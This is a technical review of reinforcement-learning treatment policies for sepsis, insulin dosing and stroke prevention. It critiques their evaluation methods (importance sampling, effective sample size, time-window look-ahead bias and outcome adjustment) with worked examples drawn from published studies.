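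The researchers built 500 models from different random selections of the training data and kept the one with the best lower confidence limit on 3,417 patients set aside to compare them. Picking the best of 500 models inflates the chosen model's score for the same reason that picking the best of 25 treatments does. Testing the chosen policy on eRI patients, whose data played no part in the choice, was the right way to address this. On these patients, the AI Clinician had a median estimated value of 84.5, with the middle half of the estimates between 84.3 and 87.7. The clinicians' own policy scored 56.9.

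Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the value of the AI Clinician's treatments was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians". They wrote that the system could improve outcomes, and that lowering sepsis mortality by even a small percentage would save tens of thousands of lives a year, but they called for clinical trials before it was used. In Imperial College London's press release, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Kate Wighton went further, writing that the technology had been "found to predict the best treatment strategy".

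Comparing the two scores with actual mortality makes the result harder to believe. A patient who survives a stay of 14 intervals scores 100 × 0.99¹³, or about 88. Hospital mortality among the eRI patients was 16.4%, so ordinary care should score roughly 88 × (0.836 − 0.164), or 59. The clinicians' estimated score of 56.9 is close to this.

The AI Clinician's estimated value is consistent with a group of patients in which almost nobody dies. A survivor with the full 72 hours of data (18 intervals) has a return of 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.3, and one with 14 intervals has a return of 87.75. These values almost exactly match the ends of the estimates' interquartile range. The same pattern appears in another test, in which Komorowski and colleagues delayed slow laboratory results by four hours because doctors would not have had them immediately. The median and lower quartile were then both 85.1, the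 return for a survivor with 17 intervals, and the upper quartile was 86.0, the return for a survivor with 16.

Most likely, one or a few survivors had nearly all the weight in many of the repeated estimates. The article doesn't report an effective sample size, which would show whether this happened. A larger group made up entirely of survivors could produce the same numbers, but then the weighting would have selected patients who were much less ill than the rest. The remaining possibility is that the policy would nearly eliminate deaths from sepsis, but Komorowski and colleagues themselves note that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce those deaths with new treatments had failed.

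The result also depended on the estimate of the clinician policy, which is the denominator of every importance sampling ratio. When the AI Clinician was held fixed and compared with 500 versions of the clinician policy, each estimated from a different clustering of the data, its lower confidence limit was above the clinicians' upper limit in 66.4% of the versions. The claim that it was reliably better did not hold in the other third.

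### Patients who happened to receive the recommended dose

The article's other main evidence is a concordance comparison between patients whose care matched the policy and patients whose care did not. Mortality was lowest among eRI patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. It rose steadily as the difference grew, whether patients had received more or less than recommended.

The eRI patients received almost exactly the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time, but most of that agreement was on giving no vasopressor. The patients received none 83% of the time, and the AI Clinician recommended none 70% of the time, so the two must have agreed on giving none at least 53% of the time. They therefore agreed on an actual dose at most 5% of the time. Patients who do not need a vasopressor are less ill and more likely to survive, regardless of how good the policy is.

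Gottesman and colleagues had already shown how misleading this kind of comparison can be. They plotted mortality against the difference between actual and recommended doses for a policy learned from MIMIC-III, and found the same U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero difference. A policy that chose treatments at random and one that never treated anybody gave curves of the same shape, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

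For the policy of never treating, the difference from the recommended dose is the dose the patient received, so the curve shows that patients on higher doses die more often. The other curves look similar because of how the doses are grouped. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the median dose of every level except the top one is close to zero on the plot's scale. Unless a policy recommends the top level, its recommendation hardly affects the difference, and the plot again mostly shows the dose the patient received. The AI Clinician also grouped doses by quartile.

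In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged another weakness in the comparison. They had averaged the differences over each patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match. They published new plots that added up the differences regardless of direction. These plots solve the averaging problem but still compare patients some of whom were sicker than others.

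### The critique by Jeter and colleagues

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the claims made for the AI Clinician, concentrating on the treatments such a policy would suggest for individual patients. Their most damaging observation, which the reply quotes, was that "for most of the realizations, the zero-drug policy outperforms the clinician policy". In those realizations, never giving fluids or vasopressors to any sepsis patient had a higher estimated value than what doctors did.

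Komorowski and colleagues replied that using importance sampling to evaluate a policy of giving neither drug discards every patient who received either one. Only the healthiest patients remain, so the comparison with the clinicians is unfair. Gottesman and colleagues had seen the same anomaly in their own evaluation and explained it the same way.

This explanation of the high score is convincing, but it raises doubts about the method. Importance sampling should be able to evaluate a policy of no treatment if the states describe patients fully and the records include untreated patients in every state. The few severely ill patients who went untreated would get large weights and represent the many who were treated. It fails because there are too few such patients (a lack of support) or because they differ from the treated ones in ways the states do not capture (confounding). Either problem could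 also distort the estimate for the AI Clinician.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues deny that the AI Clinician benefits in this way. They argue that if the bias towards healthy patients were strong, the learned policy would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave. This argument confuses learning the policy with evaluating it. They learned the policy from the table of probabilities and used importance sampling only to score it afterwards. A policy can recommend plenty of vasopressor on average and still get its score from the few patients whose treatment matched it throughout, who may well have been in states where it recommended little. Identifying those patients would require a list of the weights, because the average dose does not show who they were.

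Some of the reply's other points are stronger. Komorowski and colleagues had published their code, but Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the results with their own model and only 5,366 patients. Such an attempt is weak evidence of whether the original results are reproducible. All of those patients had received both drugs, so their data cannot help with the decision whether to start a vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues also objected that part of the criticism rested on a single patient's chart, which could not show how the policy behaves in general.

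Jeter and colleagues also argued that nearly two-thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor and so did not need the system's advice. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this treats doctors' choices as the standard, when an algorithm might reveal treatment patterns that are "new or infrequent". But elsewhere in the same reply, they defended the policy as safe because it avoids rare decisions. The records can support a policy where it follows common practice, but there is little to gain from it there. The more the policy departs from common practice, the fewer patients there are to show whether the departure helps.

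In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues support earlier use of vasopressors by citing a randomised trial in which it controlled shock more often than standard care did. Random assignment removes the confounding, but control of shock is a short-term result. They warn in the same reply that improving short-term measures such as blood pressure can worsen long-term survival, which is why they rewarded the policy only for survival.

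Both sides essentially agreed that the AI Clinician was not ready for use. The reply describes it as a proof of concept "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, and acknowledges that the first version could have learned some wrong decisions.

### Reasons for treatment that the records leave out

Jeter and colleagues published a single patient's chart. The patient's mean arterial pressure stayed around 50 mmHg for more than ten hours, while doctors barely increased the vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues called this very unusual and thought that "external factors" probably explained it. If so, the doctors had a reason for the low dose that did not appear in the data, and learned policies go wrong when such reasons are missing.

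One such reason is a decision to stop trying to prolong life. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that doctors often withdraw vasopressors because a patient is moving to comfort care, not because the patient has improved. Intensive-care records don't label which reason applied. The share of intensive-care deaths that follow the withdrawal of life support ranges from 0% to 84% across studies, so the effect on a data set could be negligible or very large.

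A policy that imitates clinicians could learn to reduce the drug as a patient gets worse, whereas one that learns from outcomes, like the AI Clinician, would associate low doses with death and favor higher ones. Confounding by indication has the opposite effect, because it makes high doses look harmful. The two distortions may partly cancel out, but nobody can calculate their net effect from records that omit the doctors' intentions and some of what they saw at the bedside.

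Komorowski and colleagues tried to remove these patients by excluding anyone who had received a vasopressor, was no longer receiving it when data collection ended, and died within the next 24 hours. This exclusion is a sensible approximation and the only part of the design aimed at an unrecorded reason for treatment. It misses patients who died later and those whose doctors decided not to raise the dose or never to start the drug.

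The definition also depends on the outcome. Suppose doctors stop the vasopressor in 100 patients who seem to be recovering, and ten of them unexpectedly die within a day. If data collection ended when the drug stopped, the rule removes those ten and keeps the other 90, so stopping the drug appears to have caused no early deaths.

Besides unrecorded reasons, a limited choice of treatments can make a policy depart from practice. Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy that could decide only when to intubate patients (put them on a breathing tube). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did, because the algorithm had learned to recognise patients who needed more care and intubation was the only care it could recommend. When they added fluids and vasopressors to the options, the excess disappeared. The AI Clinician controls two treatments and leaves out others that matter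 in sepsis, such as antibiotics and surgery to remove the source of infection, so its recommendations could contain a milder form of the same error.

### How far the policy depends on its design

The policies that Gottesman and colleagues learned from the same database tended to give the sickest patients very little treatment, while the AI Clinician gives more vasopressor on average than doctors did. The two findings cover different groups of patients, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but they are a reason to ask how much of a policy comes from the data and how much from choices made in building it.

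The number of states is one of those choices. When Gottesman and colleagues increased it from 100 to 200, using the same patients, the new policy chose the same treatment as the original only 14% of the time, even less often than a policy learned from a new random start. Two policies that agree this rarely can't both be close to the best one unless many treatments work about equally well.

Neural networks can take the patient's measurements directly, so they do not need clustering. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* summarises an earlier sepsis policy by Raghu and colleagues that used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values. The policy chose from the same five levels of each drug and was trained with a variant of the algorithm intended to reduce overestimation of Q-values. The main evidence for the policy was again a plot in which mortality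 was lowest when doctors' doses matched the recommended ones.

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) tested how stable this type of policy is. The researchers retrained the sepsis network while varying the input measurements, the part of the network that summarises the patient's history, the interval length, the reward and the random starting values. These changes could substantially alter the learned policy. The random starting values are the most troubling of these because researchers have no medical reason to prefer one set to another, whereas they can defend a choice of reward or interval length on medical grounds.

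The evaluation method matters just as much. Gottesman and colleagues scored a learned policy, the clinicians, random treatment and no treatment with two forms of weighted importance sampling. One form also used a model of the patients to reduce the variance of the estimates, and it ranked the learned policy above the clinicians. Without the model, that advantage disappeared and giving no treatment scored highest. The model itself overestimated the learned policy's performance, so the lower-variance estimate was probably also more biased.

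*Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) criticizes the field for having no agreed standard for evaluation, with different sepsis studies using different estimators. It reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data, in some of which random policies scored higher than learned ones. The learned policies in those experiments may really have been worse than random treatment, but more probably the evaluation methods cannot tell good treatment from bad.

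### Later evaluations

The shortage of matching patients that Gottesman and colleagues found has continued in newer work. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues with an effective sample size of 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions, and reports its own figures for five policies on 500 patients:

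| Policy | Effective sample size | Largest single weight (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 500 | 1 |
| Random treatment | 1.0 | 494 |
| Neural network estimating Q-values | 1.0 | 500 |
| Language model alone | 2.1 | 317 |
| Language model with selection by estimated value | 1.9 | 333 |

The weights add up to 500, so a single patient had nearly all the weight in the neural network's evaluation. The estimated value of the network's policy therefore depends almost entirely on whether that patient lived. The clinicians' figure is perfect only because evaluating their policy requires no reweighting.

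These numbers are so low, with the weight concentrated on one or two people, even though a cap limited how much any single decision could change a weight. For the language model alone, the cap affected 89% of the decisions. Capping makes the weights less extreme, but the reweighted patients then no longer represent the policy under evaluation, and the mismatch grows as the cap affects more decisions.

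Fitted Q-evaluation does not have this problem, and the 2026 study rightly points out that the effective sample size of the weights differs from the number of patients available to fit such a model. But when a policy so rarely matches clinicians' choices, many of the Q-values in the average must be for treatments that similar patients rarely received.

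## Insulin and sepsis records in which cause and effect change places

The AI Clinician's four-hour intervals became the usual choice in later work on sepsis. Ten of the 13 sepsis studies listed in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) used only four-hour intervals. But nurses and doctors take measurements and change doses at irregular times, often within minutes of a change in the patient. Dividing a stay into equal intervals reduces the events in each one to a single state, usually based on average measurements, and a single action, such as the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose. This discards the order of events within the interval, so the algorithm has no record of whether a measurement came before or after a treatment.

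### A worked example

Suppose a patient with sepsis has an average arterial pressure of 71 mmHg at 05:00 and 69 at 07:00. At 08:15 the pressure is down to 52, and at 08:30 the doctor starts a vasopressor. The next readings are 66 at 09:00, 72 at 10:00 and 74 at 11:00, and from 12:00 to 16:00 the pressure averages 75. With four-hour windows starting at 04:00, the three window averages are 70, 66 and 75. The same treatment can then appear in the training data in different ways:

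| Version of events | State | Action | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 52 at 08:15 | vasopressor at 08:30 | 74 at 11:00 |
| Treatment paired with its own window | 66 (08:00–12:00) | vasopressor | 75 (12:00–16:00) |
| Treatment paired with the previous window | 70 (04:00–08:00) | vasopressor | 66 (08:00–12:00) |

In the second row, three of the four readings behind the average of 66 were taken after the drug was started. The algorithm treats that average as the reason for the treatment, although much of it is the treatment's effect. This is look-ahead bias, because the state contains information that nobody had when the decision was made.

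Look-ahead also sorts patients by how well they responded. A second patient might also have a pressure of 52 when the doctor starts the drug but hardly respond, with later readings of 53, 55 and 56 and a window average of 54. The two patients were equally ill when treatment began, but the data show one treated at a pressure of 66 and the other at 54. If patients who fail to respond die more often, the drug will look useless at low pressures and effective at higher ones, where patients hardly need it. A policy learned from such data could withhold the drug from patients who need it and treat others unnecessarily.

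### Shifting the treatment by one window

Shengpu Tang, Jiayu Yao, Jenna Wiens and Sonali Parbhoo examined this mistake in *Off by a beat* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). According to a press release from Emory University, where Tang works, 80% of the papers they found on reinforcement learning for sepsis made it, including some of their own. Policies learned this way would recommend too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states.

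The researchers also ran simulations based on clinical data. The policy learned from the misaligned records did not change mortality, but the one learned after the alignment was corrected lowered it by 8–10%. Emory University does not specify whether this is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. If 20% of patients would otherwise die, mortality would be 18% after a relative fall of 10%, but 10% after a fall of ten percentage points.

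Shifting the action index back by one step corrects this and gives the third row of the table. The state from 04:00 to 08:00 is now paired with the treatment given from 08:00 to 12:00. Everything in that state is available by 08:00, when the policy makes its recommendation, so the look-ahead is gone. The correction requires no extra data and can be applied to records already cut into windows.

Testing on more records will not reveal the mistake if researchers prepare those records in the same way. In the example, a policy that recommends a vasopressor at a pressure of 66 matches the records of patients who responded well. Importance sampling gives those patients extra weight, and their survival raises the policy's score. Tang describes the resulting scores as "inflated".

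### Insulin given in response to a missing measurement

After the shift, the third row of the table has a different problem, because its outcome includes the reading of 52 that prompted the treatment. The drug appears to have lowered the patient's pressure from 70 to 66, although the pressure rose from 52 to 74 after treatment. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, call this causal inversion and looked for it in the records of patients receiving insulin.

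The study covered 12,238 patients on continuous insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the intensive-care database behind the AI Clinician. It paired glucose readings with insulin changes within the next four hours that seemed to be a clinician's reaction. In 39,342 pairs, a reading above 10 mmol/L came before an increase in insulin, with a median delay of 14 minutes. In another 2,049, a reading below 3.9 mmol/L came before a reduction or a stop, with a median delay of eight minutes.

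Frost and colleagues cut the records into windows of one, two, three and four hours and paired each treatment with the previous window, as the correction requires. When a reading and the response to it fall in the same window, this pairing treats the reading as if it came after the response. That happened to more than 70% of the pairs, and the share rose with window length. The share is so high because the delays are short. If a reading can come at any point in a one-hour window, a response 14 minutes later falls in the same window 46 times out of 60, or 77% of the time. In a four-hour window, the figure is 94%. The faster a clinician responds to an emergency, the more likely this method is to reverse the order of the reading and the response.

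This count does not measure how much harm the reversal does. If a patient's glucose averaged 13 in the previous window and was 14 in the reading that prompted the change, giving more insulin is reasonable at either level. The reversal matters most after a sudden change, as in the blood-pressure example. Some of the pairs may be coincidences, because Frost and colleagues inferred the reason for each insulin change from its timing and direction.

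Averaging the readings in a window also distorts the state, whichever window supplies it. A dangerously low glucose of 3.2 and a later reading of 8.8 average 6.0, which looks normal. Frost and colleagues found that averaging hid many high and low readings. Windows also often merged two or more insulin changes into one action, so a dose that a clinician raised and then lowered could appear as a moderate dose that the clinician never chose.

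An earlier paper by Schulam and Saria (2018), *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, classifies the problem as a form of confounding. The reading of 52 influenced both the treatment and what happened next, but averaging removed it from the state. It is therefore an unrecorded cause in the data the algorithm uses, although it is still in the original records.

Schulam and Saria tested how large the error could become by simulating a measurement that moves like a weight on a spring. Treatment was more likely when recent readings were low, and only about one reading in five was recorded. They averaged the readings over windows of 10, 20 or 25 time steps but kept the exact timing of the treatments. When treatment did not depend on the readings, every model estimated its effect correctly. As the dependence grew stronger, the models with longer windows became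 less accurate, and those with windows of 20 and 25 steps made the helpful treatment appear harmful. A model that used the actual times of the readings remained accurate. The researchers had supplied the correct value of everything except the treatment effect, so the reversal came from the averaging and not from a poor estimate of another part of the model.

### A trial on simulated patients with diabetes

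Frost and colleagues used the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes to test what happens when a learned policy treats a patient, which neither the insulin records nor the spring simulation can show. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this simulator in place of animal studies for some insulin-delivery systems. Of its virtual patients, they used 10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children, with 18 of the 30 for training, six for choosing when to stop training and six for the final test.

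The simulator calculates blood glucose every ten minutes for up to 48 hours. A computer policy trained by trial and error in the simulator made the clinician's decisions. Frost and colleagues used a version that had reached only about 70–80% of its best performance, to leave room for improvement. The policy set the insulin rate at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours, and its decisions produced ten million steps of data.

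They prepared one version of these data with the actual decision times and another that treated every ten-minute step as a new decision, so an infusion left unchanged for two hours became 12 decisions. Two more versions averaged the data over two-hour and four-hour windows and paired each action with the previous window, so they already included the one-step correction for look-ahead.

Frost and colleagues trained three algorithms on each version, repeating every combination 50 times. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded decisions. The other two, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, estimate Q-values while keeping the policy close to treatments in the data. With the actual decision times, both Q-learning methods clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. With four-hour windows, all three algorithms did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than when trained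 with the actual times. With two-hour windows, the results were in between but still no better than the simulated clinician's.

Conservative Q-learning failed even though it is designed to prevent unsafe extrapolation by staying close to the recorded combinations of state and treatment. Here those combinations were wrong, and staying close to them offers little protection if clinicians never made those decisions in those states.

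Fitted Q-evaluation did not reveal the failure either. For policies learned from windowed data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved in the simulator. It was reasonably accurate for Q-learning policies trained on the actual decision times, and fairly accurate for those trained on separate ten-minute decisions without averaging. The method can therefore work in this simulator, but windowed data misrepresent the relation between treatment and response, which caused errors in both the policy and its evaluation. A research team could take an inflated estimate as grounds for a trial on patients.

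Policies learned from the ten-minute version did worse than those learned from the actual decision times, even though the ten-minute version kept every reading. Frost and colleagues suggest that these policies relied on frequent chances to correct a dose and did badly when a dose stayed in place for longer. That can't fully explain the gap, because the policies also fell short when the simulator allowed a decision every ten minutes. The researchers suspect that splitting one decision into 12 gives the policy more chances to reach unfamiliar states.

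A change of schedule could also explain part of the loss with four-hour windows. In the simulator, policies made decisions either every ten minutes or at random gaps of up to two hours, so the four-hour policies never ran on the schedule they were trained on. They might do better in a hospital that used them exactly every four hours. The experiment shows that it is unsafe to train a policy on windows and then use it at other times, but not how much of the loss came from reversed events and how much from the new schedule.

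The results are also consistent with the benefit reported in *Off by a beat*. Its simulations compared misaligned windows with shifted ones, while Frost and colleagues compared shifted windows with the actual decision times and did not test misaligned windows. Shifting the treatment can be better than leaving it in its own window but still worse than not using windows.

### Keeping the actual decision times

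Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the times at which clinicians made their decisions and using a method that allows for unequal gaps. The method they used, a semi-Markov decision process, changes the Bellman update to

target for Q(s, a) = r + γ^Δt max Q(s′, a′)

Here Δt is the time until the next decision, and r is the discounted sum of the rewards collected before then. Suppose the next state has a value of 60, there is no reward on the way, and the discount factor is 0.95 per hour. The target is 57 if the next decision comes after one hour, and 0.95⁴ × 60, or about 49, if it comes after four hours. The ordinary update would give 57 in both cases if it treated each decision as one step.

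Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, had already adapted several offline algorithms in this way for patients who visit clinics at irregular intervals. In a simple simulated task with varying decision times, the adapted algorithms found the best policy and the ordinary versions did not. Few medical researchers have adopted the approach. Of 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used resampled data and only one explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

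The simulated trial is a favourable test of this remedy in some respects. The simulated clinician acted only on information in the data, so there were no hidden causes. Keeping the decision times would recover the reading of 52 in the blood-pressure example, but not an unrecorded sign such as mottled skin. Frost and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulator chose the gaps between decisions at random, regardless of the patient's condition. Real clinicians return sooner to patients who worry them, so the length of a gap may reflect something they saw but did not record.

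Hospital records may omit some decision times. The simulator recorded every decision, including decisions to keep the same dose, but a doctor who examines a patient and changes nothing may leave no entry. A data set made up only of dose changes would contain few, if any, examples of leaving treatment unchanged. However, Frost and colleagues note that their simulator supplies few measurements, which may make it more sensitive to lost information than a fuller hospital record would be. They also tested only algorithms that learn without building a model of the patient.

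### Shorter windows

A simpler option is to shorten the windows. Sun and Tang tried windows of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, using the shifted pairing throughout. To make the comparison fair, they kept the same patients and adjusted the fluid doses for window length. They learned the policies with Fujimoto and colleagues' batch-constrained Q-learning, which considers only treatments that clinicians were likely enough to choose.

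They then tested each policy on records cut into each of the four window lengths. When they tested a four-hour policy on one-hour records, they repeated its choice for four steps. In the opposite case, they assumed that a one-hour policy would keep its first choice for the whole four hours. Survival scored 100 and death 0, so a policy's value is its estimated survival rate in per cent. The clinicians' figure was 94.1. For policies that used a fixed estimate of the clinician policy, weighted importance sampling gave these results:

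| Window used for learning | Value on one-hour records (95% interval) | Effective sample size | Value on four-hour records (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 48 | 94.9 (92.7–96.9) | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 47 | 94.9 (92.7–96.8) | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 26 | 94.9 (92.5–96.7) | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 50 | 94.4 (92.0–96.3) | 144 |

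Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour windows gave the best and most stable results overall, but the evidence is weak because the intervals overlap and most of them include the clinicians' own figure. The four-hour policy has the highest value on one-hour records, but also the smallest effective sample size. The pattern changed when Sun and Tang learned the estimate of the clinician policy along with the Q-values, and one of the resulting policies scored 96.9 with an effective sample size of only 2.2.

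Shorter windows also make importance sampling harder, because each stay contains more decisions. In a test set of about 2,750 stays, the effective sample size fell from 306 with eight-hour windows to 48 with one-hour windows. These figures are for the policies with a fixed estimate of the clinician policy, each tested on windows of the length used to train it.

Even one-hour windows are long compared with a clinician's reaction time, and in the insulin records they still reversed the order of most readings and responses. Windows of 14 minutes, the median delay between a high glucose reading and the response, would divide a 48-hour stay into more than 200 decisions and still put many of the faster responses in the same window as the reading that prompted them.

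## Stroke drugs and an improvement that disappeared on adjustment

Dividing a record into time windows matters less when the record contains only two decisions. After a stroke, physicians choose drugs to prevent another one, first in the acute phase and again at discharge. Rhee (2026) trained treatment policies for these two decisions on the records of 44,894 Korean patients. At first, the policies seemed slightly better than the physicians. Most of the gain disappeared when Rhee subtracted the part of each patient's outcome that a model could predict from baseline features. Rhee concludes that the reward had been confounded. The result is a good reason to distrust the gain, but Rhee's explanation is doubtful because the subtraction should not affect a comparison between policies.

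Rhee, the study's only author, works for JLK, a medical AI company. All the patients come from one registry, whose records other researchers cannot freely obtain. The Machine Learning for Healthcare conference (MLHC) accepted the paper for its August 2026 meeting. MLHC uses double-blind review for all submissions, according to its *Call for Papers*.

### Six drug strategies

The patients had ischaemic strokes, in which a clot blocks the blood supply to part of the brain. Antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin stop blood platelets from clumping. Anticoagulants act on a different part of the clotting process and are the usual choice for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that allows clots to form in the heart. Statins lower cholesterol. Rhee sorted the prescriptions at discharge into six strategies:

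| Strategy | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two antiplatelet drugs | 26,430 | 58.9% |
| Anticoagulant and statin | 7,292 | 16.2% |
| Antiplatelet drug and statin | 6,758 | 15.1% |
| None of these drugs | 2,531 | 5.6% |
| Anticoagulant alone | 1,122 | 2.5% |
| One antiplatelet drug alone | 761 | 1.7% |

The most common strategy has about 35 times as many patients as the rarest. Rhee used only admissions from April 2018 onwards, because a new Korean guideline had changed prescribing and including older records would have mixed two kinds of practice.

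Rhee tried five families of algorithm and 14 rewards, but not every combination. All five families were trained on the same reward, and none showed a gain over physicians distinguishable from zero. Implicit Q-learning did worse than the physicians. Rhee used only conservative Q-learning for the main experiments.

### The estimated gains

The outcome is the patient's score on the modified Rankin scale three months after the stroke, from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead). The standard reward divides the score by six and reverses its sign, so a better recovery gives a higher reward. It also includes terms for death and good recovery. One variant adds a penalty if the patient deteriorates soon after the stroke.

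To adjust the reward, Rhee trained a model of many small decision trees to predict the three-month score from 743 features that exclude treatment. The model explained 70% of the variation between patients. The adjusted reward is the actual outcome minus the predicted one, so a patient with a severe stroke who recovers better than expected now gets a higher reward than one with a mild stroke who recovers as expected. "Full adjustment" also adjusts the penalty for early deterioration in this way.

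Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) to estimate each policy's gain over the physicians. By Rhee's conversion, a gain of 0.167 corresponds to one point on the Rankin scale.

| Reward | Estimated gain (95% interval) | p | Rankin points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 (+0.0001 to +0.0140) | 0.048 | 0.04 |
| With deterioration penalty | +0.0101 (+0.0058 to +0.0145) | 0.0002 | 0.06 |
| Adjusted outcome | +0.0033 (−0.0011 to +0.0077) | 0.132 | 0.02 |
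| Full adjustment | +0.0025 (−0.0024 to +0.0075) | 0.291 | 0.015 |

The standard result was fragile even before adjustment. Rhee tested 14 rewards, so the corrected threshold for significance is 0.0036, and only the result with the deterioration penalty meets it. The intervals come from 15 training runs on overlapping sets of patients, and the standard gain is no longer significant under a stricter calculation that counts only three of those runs as independent. The drop from +0.0069 to +0.0033 is also small compared with the width of the two intervals.

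All the gains are small on the Rankin scale, with even the largest equivalent to about one patient in 16 improving by a single point. Rhee calls the average gains clinically small compared with a one-point change, the smallest that stroke researchers often regard as important. But that comparison can understate the benefit of a treatment that helps a few patients a lot and most not at all. *The Challenge of Designing Stroke Trials That Change Practice* (Goyal, McDonough and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers have no clear consensus on how to judge clinical significance. Rhee also accepts that smaller effects could matter across a whole population.

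### Estimates that Rhee rejected

Importance sampling was useless here because the effective sample size was 0.21% of the cohort, or about 94 patients, and the largest single weight was nearly a quadrillion. For patients with atrial fibrillation, the learned policy recommended an anticoagulant alone much more often than physicians did, and only 2.5% of all patients had received that treatment. Rhee had programmed the system to rule out antiplatelet drugs alone for patients with atrial fibrillation, so part of the disagreement may not have been learned.

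Some researchers skip off-policy evaluation and estimate a policy's value directly from its learned Q-values. These estimates tend to be too high, because choosing the highest Q-value favors overestimates. In about 450 runs, the direct estimates were between 5 and 131 times as large as the FQE estimates. If a true gain were 0.0069, an estimate 131 times as large would be 0.90, close to the difference between every patient dying and every patient recovering without symptoms. Rhee suggests, while calling it speculative, that gains of 0.10 to 0.32 in other studies might shrink to between 0.001 and 0.003 under FQE. The ratio varies too much within this one registry to be used to correct results from other studies.

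### The two-by-two experiment

Rhee adjusted the final outcome and the deterioration penalty separately to find out which part of the reward produced the gain of +0.0101. Adjusting only the final outcome changed the estimate to −0.0065, significantly worse than the physicians. Adjusting the penalty as well raised it to +0.0025.

Rhee reports that the final outcome accounted for 218.6% of the change. This percentage is the first step's reduction in the estimate (0.0167) divided by the total fall (0.0076), calculated before rounding. The second step raised the estimate by 0.0090, but this rise could easily be due to chance (p = 0.279). Rhee interprets this to mean that severe strokes cause both early deterioration and poor recovery, so the penalty strengthens a distortion already present in the outcome.

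The result was similar with Rankin scores after one year. For 35,744 patients, the standard gain was +0.0133 (p = 0.001) and the adjusted gain was −0.0004 (p = 0.843). These patients came from the same registry and most were already in the three-month analysis, so the pattern holds for a later outcome but may not hold for other patients.

### Why the adjustment should not change the gain

Rhee calls the supposed cause reward-embedded confounding. Severity affects the outcome, the outcome determines the reward, and a policy can therefore appear to be good because of how ill the patients were. But both policies in the comparison are supposed to treat the same patients. Suppose half have mild strokes and half severe ones, with these average rewards:

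| Patients | Physicians | New policy | Predicted | Physicians, adjusted | New policy, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.10 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Severe | −0.60 | −0.58 | −0.60 | 0 | +0.02 |
| Average | −0.35 | −0.335 | −0.35 | 0 | +0.015 |

The gain is 0.015 before and after the adjustment. In general, if f(X) is the outcome predicted from baseline features X, the subtraction lowers every policy's value by the average of f(X), which cancels out:

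(value of new policy − average f) − (value of physicians − average f) = value of new policy − value of physicians

Discounting makes no difference, because every patient has two decisions. The size of the prediction error also makes no difference, as long as treatment cannot affect the features in X.

Statisticians have used this fact to improve treatment rules. Zhou, Mayer-Hamblett and colleagues (2015), in *Residual Weighted Learning for Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules*, prove that for a single decision, subtracting any function of the patient's baseline features from the outcome leaves the best rule unchanged. They subtract a prediction because doing so makes estimates from small samples less variable, and *Augmented Outcome-weighted Learning for Optimal Treatment Regimes* (2017) does so for the same reason. Rhee's interval also narrowed by over a third when the adjusted outcome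 replaced the standard one.

With exact estimation, then, a true gain of +0.0069 would have stayed at +0.0069, and confounding by an unrecorded cause would have remained too. The estimate most likely changed because of error in the fitted model. Severity affects the Rankin score far more than the choice of drug does. If a neural network fits the effect of severity slightly wrongly, and some drugs go mostly to milder cases, the estimated benefit of those drugs can include part of the patients' better prognosis. Subtracting the prediction first reduces this error because it leaves less of the severity effect for the network to fit.

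One of Rhee's other analyses supports this explanation. Rhee trained one model to predict outcomes for patients on statins and another for patients not on them, then took the difference between the predictions as the drug's effect. The subtraction lowers a patient's two predictions equally, so it should leave the difference unchanged, but the difference fell by 75%, from +0.0355 to +0.0088. The two models used 719 of the 743 features, and the other 24 hardly varied, so leaving them out cannot explain much of the fall. But only 4,403 patients had gone without statins, too few for a reliable model with so many features. Women aged 75 or over had the most severe strokes and the lowest statin use, so a model that adjusts too little for severity would make statins look better than they are.

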